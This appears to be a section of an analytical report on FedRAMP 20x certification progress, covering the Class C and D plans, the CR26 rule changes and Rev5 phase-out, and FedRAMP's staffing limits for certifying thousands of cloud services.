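No company appears to have announced a second full Class C certification, or a first full Class B certification, between 3 November and early December. More than three months after applications opened, Perplexity was still the only company known to have passed. The year-end holidays and the new vulnerability rules may slow the next few applicants, although pilot participants have already worked with an earlier version of those rules.

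On 3 December, Zendesk announced that its customer service software had joined the Marketplace "as it begins its path" to Class C. The company plans to include its AI agents, which could answer residents' questions about benefits and permits. Zendesk has two years just to schedule an assessment, so an agency that plans to use a certified Zendesk service in 2027 should first ask how far the company has got.

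The next full certifications may well come from the pilots. In July, FedRAMP removed the 12-month limit on pilot certifications and set those services' annual assessment dates to 7 March 2027. Until then, pilot providers must show at their quarterly meetings that they are making progress towards the full rules, or FedRAMP will revoke their certifications and remove them from the Marketplace. About 26 services in Classes B and C, including ChatGPT, held pilot certifications in early November. If most of them finish on time, FedRAMP will have far more full certifications by the spring, but few of the services will be new to government.

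### The end of Rev5

The Consolidated Rules for 2026 (CR26) also change Rev5, so its providers will have to adapt well before they move to 20x.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 December 2026 | Vulnerability rules become mandatory for Rev5 and 20x |
| 1 January 2027 | FedRAMP begins enforcing CR26 generally, with separate grace periods for many rules |
| 7 March 2027 | Grace period for the vulnerability rules ends |
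| 11 June 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 certifications |
| 31 December 2028 | Earliest date on which existing Rev5 certifications could end |

Rev5 providers must replace most of their Word and Excel documents with structured data that software can read. FedRAMP has also abolished their "plans of action and milestones", the schedules for fixing known weaknesses, because companies mostly used them to tolerate weaknesses for long periods. Providers will instead list the weaknesses they have accepted. Existing Rev5 services have until April 2027 to comply with the rules on quarterly reports, with a grace period until October.

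These changes make the two types more similar and should make the eventual move easier. They also give companies a reason to skip Rev5, since a company starting today might spend heavily on a Rev5 package that it has to replace within two years. Rev5 still makes sense for a company that has a sponsor and has nearly finished, or one that needs Class D before FedRAMP opens it under 20x.

FedRAMP had about 520 Rev5 services in early November. If Rev5 certifications ended on 31 December 2028 and every provider moved to 20x, FedRAMP would have to convert about 21 services a month from now on. In its busiest known year, fiscal 2025, it completed about 12 certifications a month, Rev5 and 20x combined. FedRAMP has said that existing certifications will last until "at least" that date in 2028, so it can extend the deadline, and it will probably need to.

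### Plans for Class D

Class D covers the services that matter most to agencies, so FedRAMP left it until last. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* reported in June that its pilot would start in the first or second quarter of fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to March 2027).

FedRAMP published two proposals in the autumn. The first, on 9 September, concerned separate "development tracks" for Class D, and FedRAMP published a notice with updates on it on 16 November. The second, on 15 October, concerned pilot requirements for "cloud-hosted" services, presumably products that run on another company's cloud. Starting with these services would make sense, as it did in the first pilot, because their hosts may already have passed a FedRAMP review. A company that runs its own infrastructure must prove much more.

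CR26 already contains many of the Class D requirements. A provider should run twice as many automated methods as at Class C and evaluate vulnerabilities within two days. It then has 12 hours to reduce the most serious kind, compared with two days at Class C. To meet these deadlines and the 15-minute incident notice, a Class D provider will need staff or reliable automation available at all hours.

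The hardest cases will be large existing products such as GCC High, which FedRAMP authorized at the High level. If Rev5 ends and Microsoft wants to keep a certification at that level, it will have to produce the kind of data-flow evidence it never gave FedRAMP. FedRAMP could test its method on small, modern services first and still learn little about whether the method works for large existing ones.

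### Whether FedRAMP can certify thousands of services

OMB wants FedRAMP to offer "many thousands" of services, and recent growth has been far too slow for that. The 144 certifications of fiscal 2025 brought the total to about 500, but over the next 13 months the total grew by only about 60. The number of new certifications was probably higher than that, because some services leave the Marketplace. FedRAMP also lost six weeks to the autumn shutdown, and many companies may have waited for 20x to open. Still, FedRAMP appears to have grown more slowly in its second year of reform than in its first.

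To reach even 2,000 services by the end of 2028, FedRAMP would have to add about 55 a month, more than four times its pace in fiscal 2025. That does not include the work of moving 520 services from Rev5.

There are good reasons to expect faster growth. Companies no longer need to find a sponsor, and FedRAMP granted the first full certifications in Classes A and C within two months of opening applications for each. The rules should also be easier to plan for because FedRAMP intends to keep them stable through 2028, according to MeriTalk. The July inbox test showed that a small team can contact more than 650 services and get an answer from nearly all of them.

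Staffing is the main reason for doubt. FedRAMP had about two dozen people in March 2026, short of its goal of 43. That month it also began inviting people to join a "FedRAMP Cybersecurity Service", so its numbers may have risen since. If 20 staff each spent 1,800 hours a year only reviewing applications, they would have about 54 hours for each service at a rate of 55 services a month. By comparison, FedRAMP spent 480 hours on GCC High without reaching a clear answer.

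GCC High was an extreme case, and 54 hours may be plenty for a well-organized Class A package. For a Class C service with 92 automated methods, 54 hours allows about 35 minutes per method and no time for anything else. FedRAMP would have to rely heavily on its own software and on the independent assessors.

The supply of assessors can grow without more federal money, because providers pay them. Perplexity's certification suggests that a firm fairly new to FedRAMP, such as 360 Advanced, can do the work. But every Class C service needs a full assessment every year, so demand will keep rising even if applications level off. FedRAMP also expects assessors to take part in its review of each application and explain their findings. If many new firms enter the market at once, FedRAMP will have to spend more time checking whether they are competent, or accept assessments of less consistent quality.

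Certified services also keep taking up FedRAMP's time. With 2,000 certified services, providers would issue 8,000 quarterly reports a year, plus incident notices and corrective action plans. If FedRAMP puts most of its staff on new applications, as it did to clear the backlog in fiscal 2025, it will have fewer people to notice when a certified provider stops meeting the rules.

FedRAMP could plausibly reach thousands of certifications if most of the new services are in Class A, where reviews are short and companies can reuse their commercial audits. Agencies would have more tools to try, but many of those tools would not have enough evidence to support routine work with internal data. Unless FedRAMP hires many more reviewers or automates most of its own review, a few hundred full Class C certifications by the end of 2028 seems more realistic than thousands.
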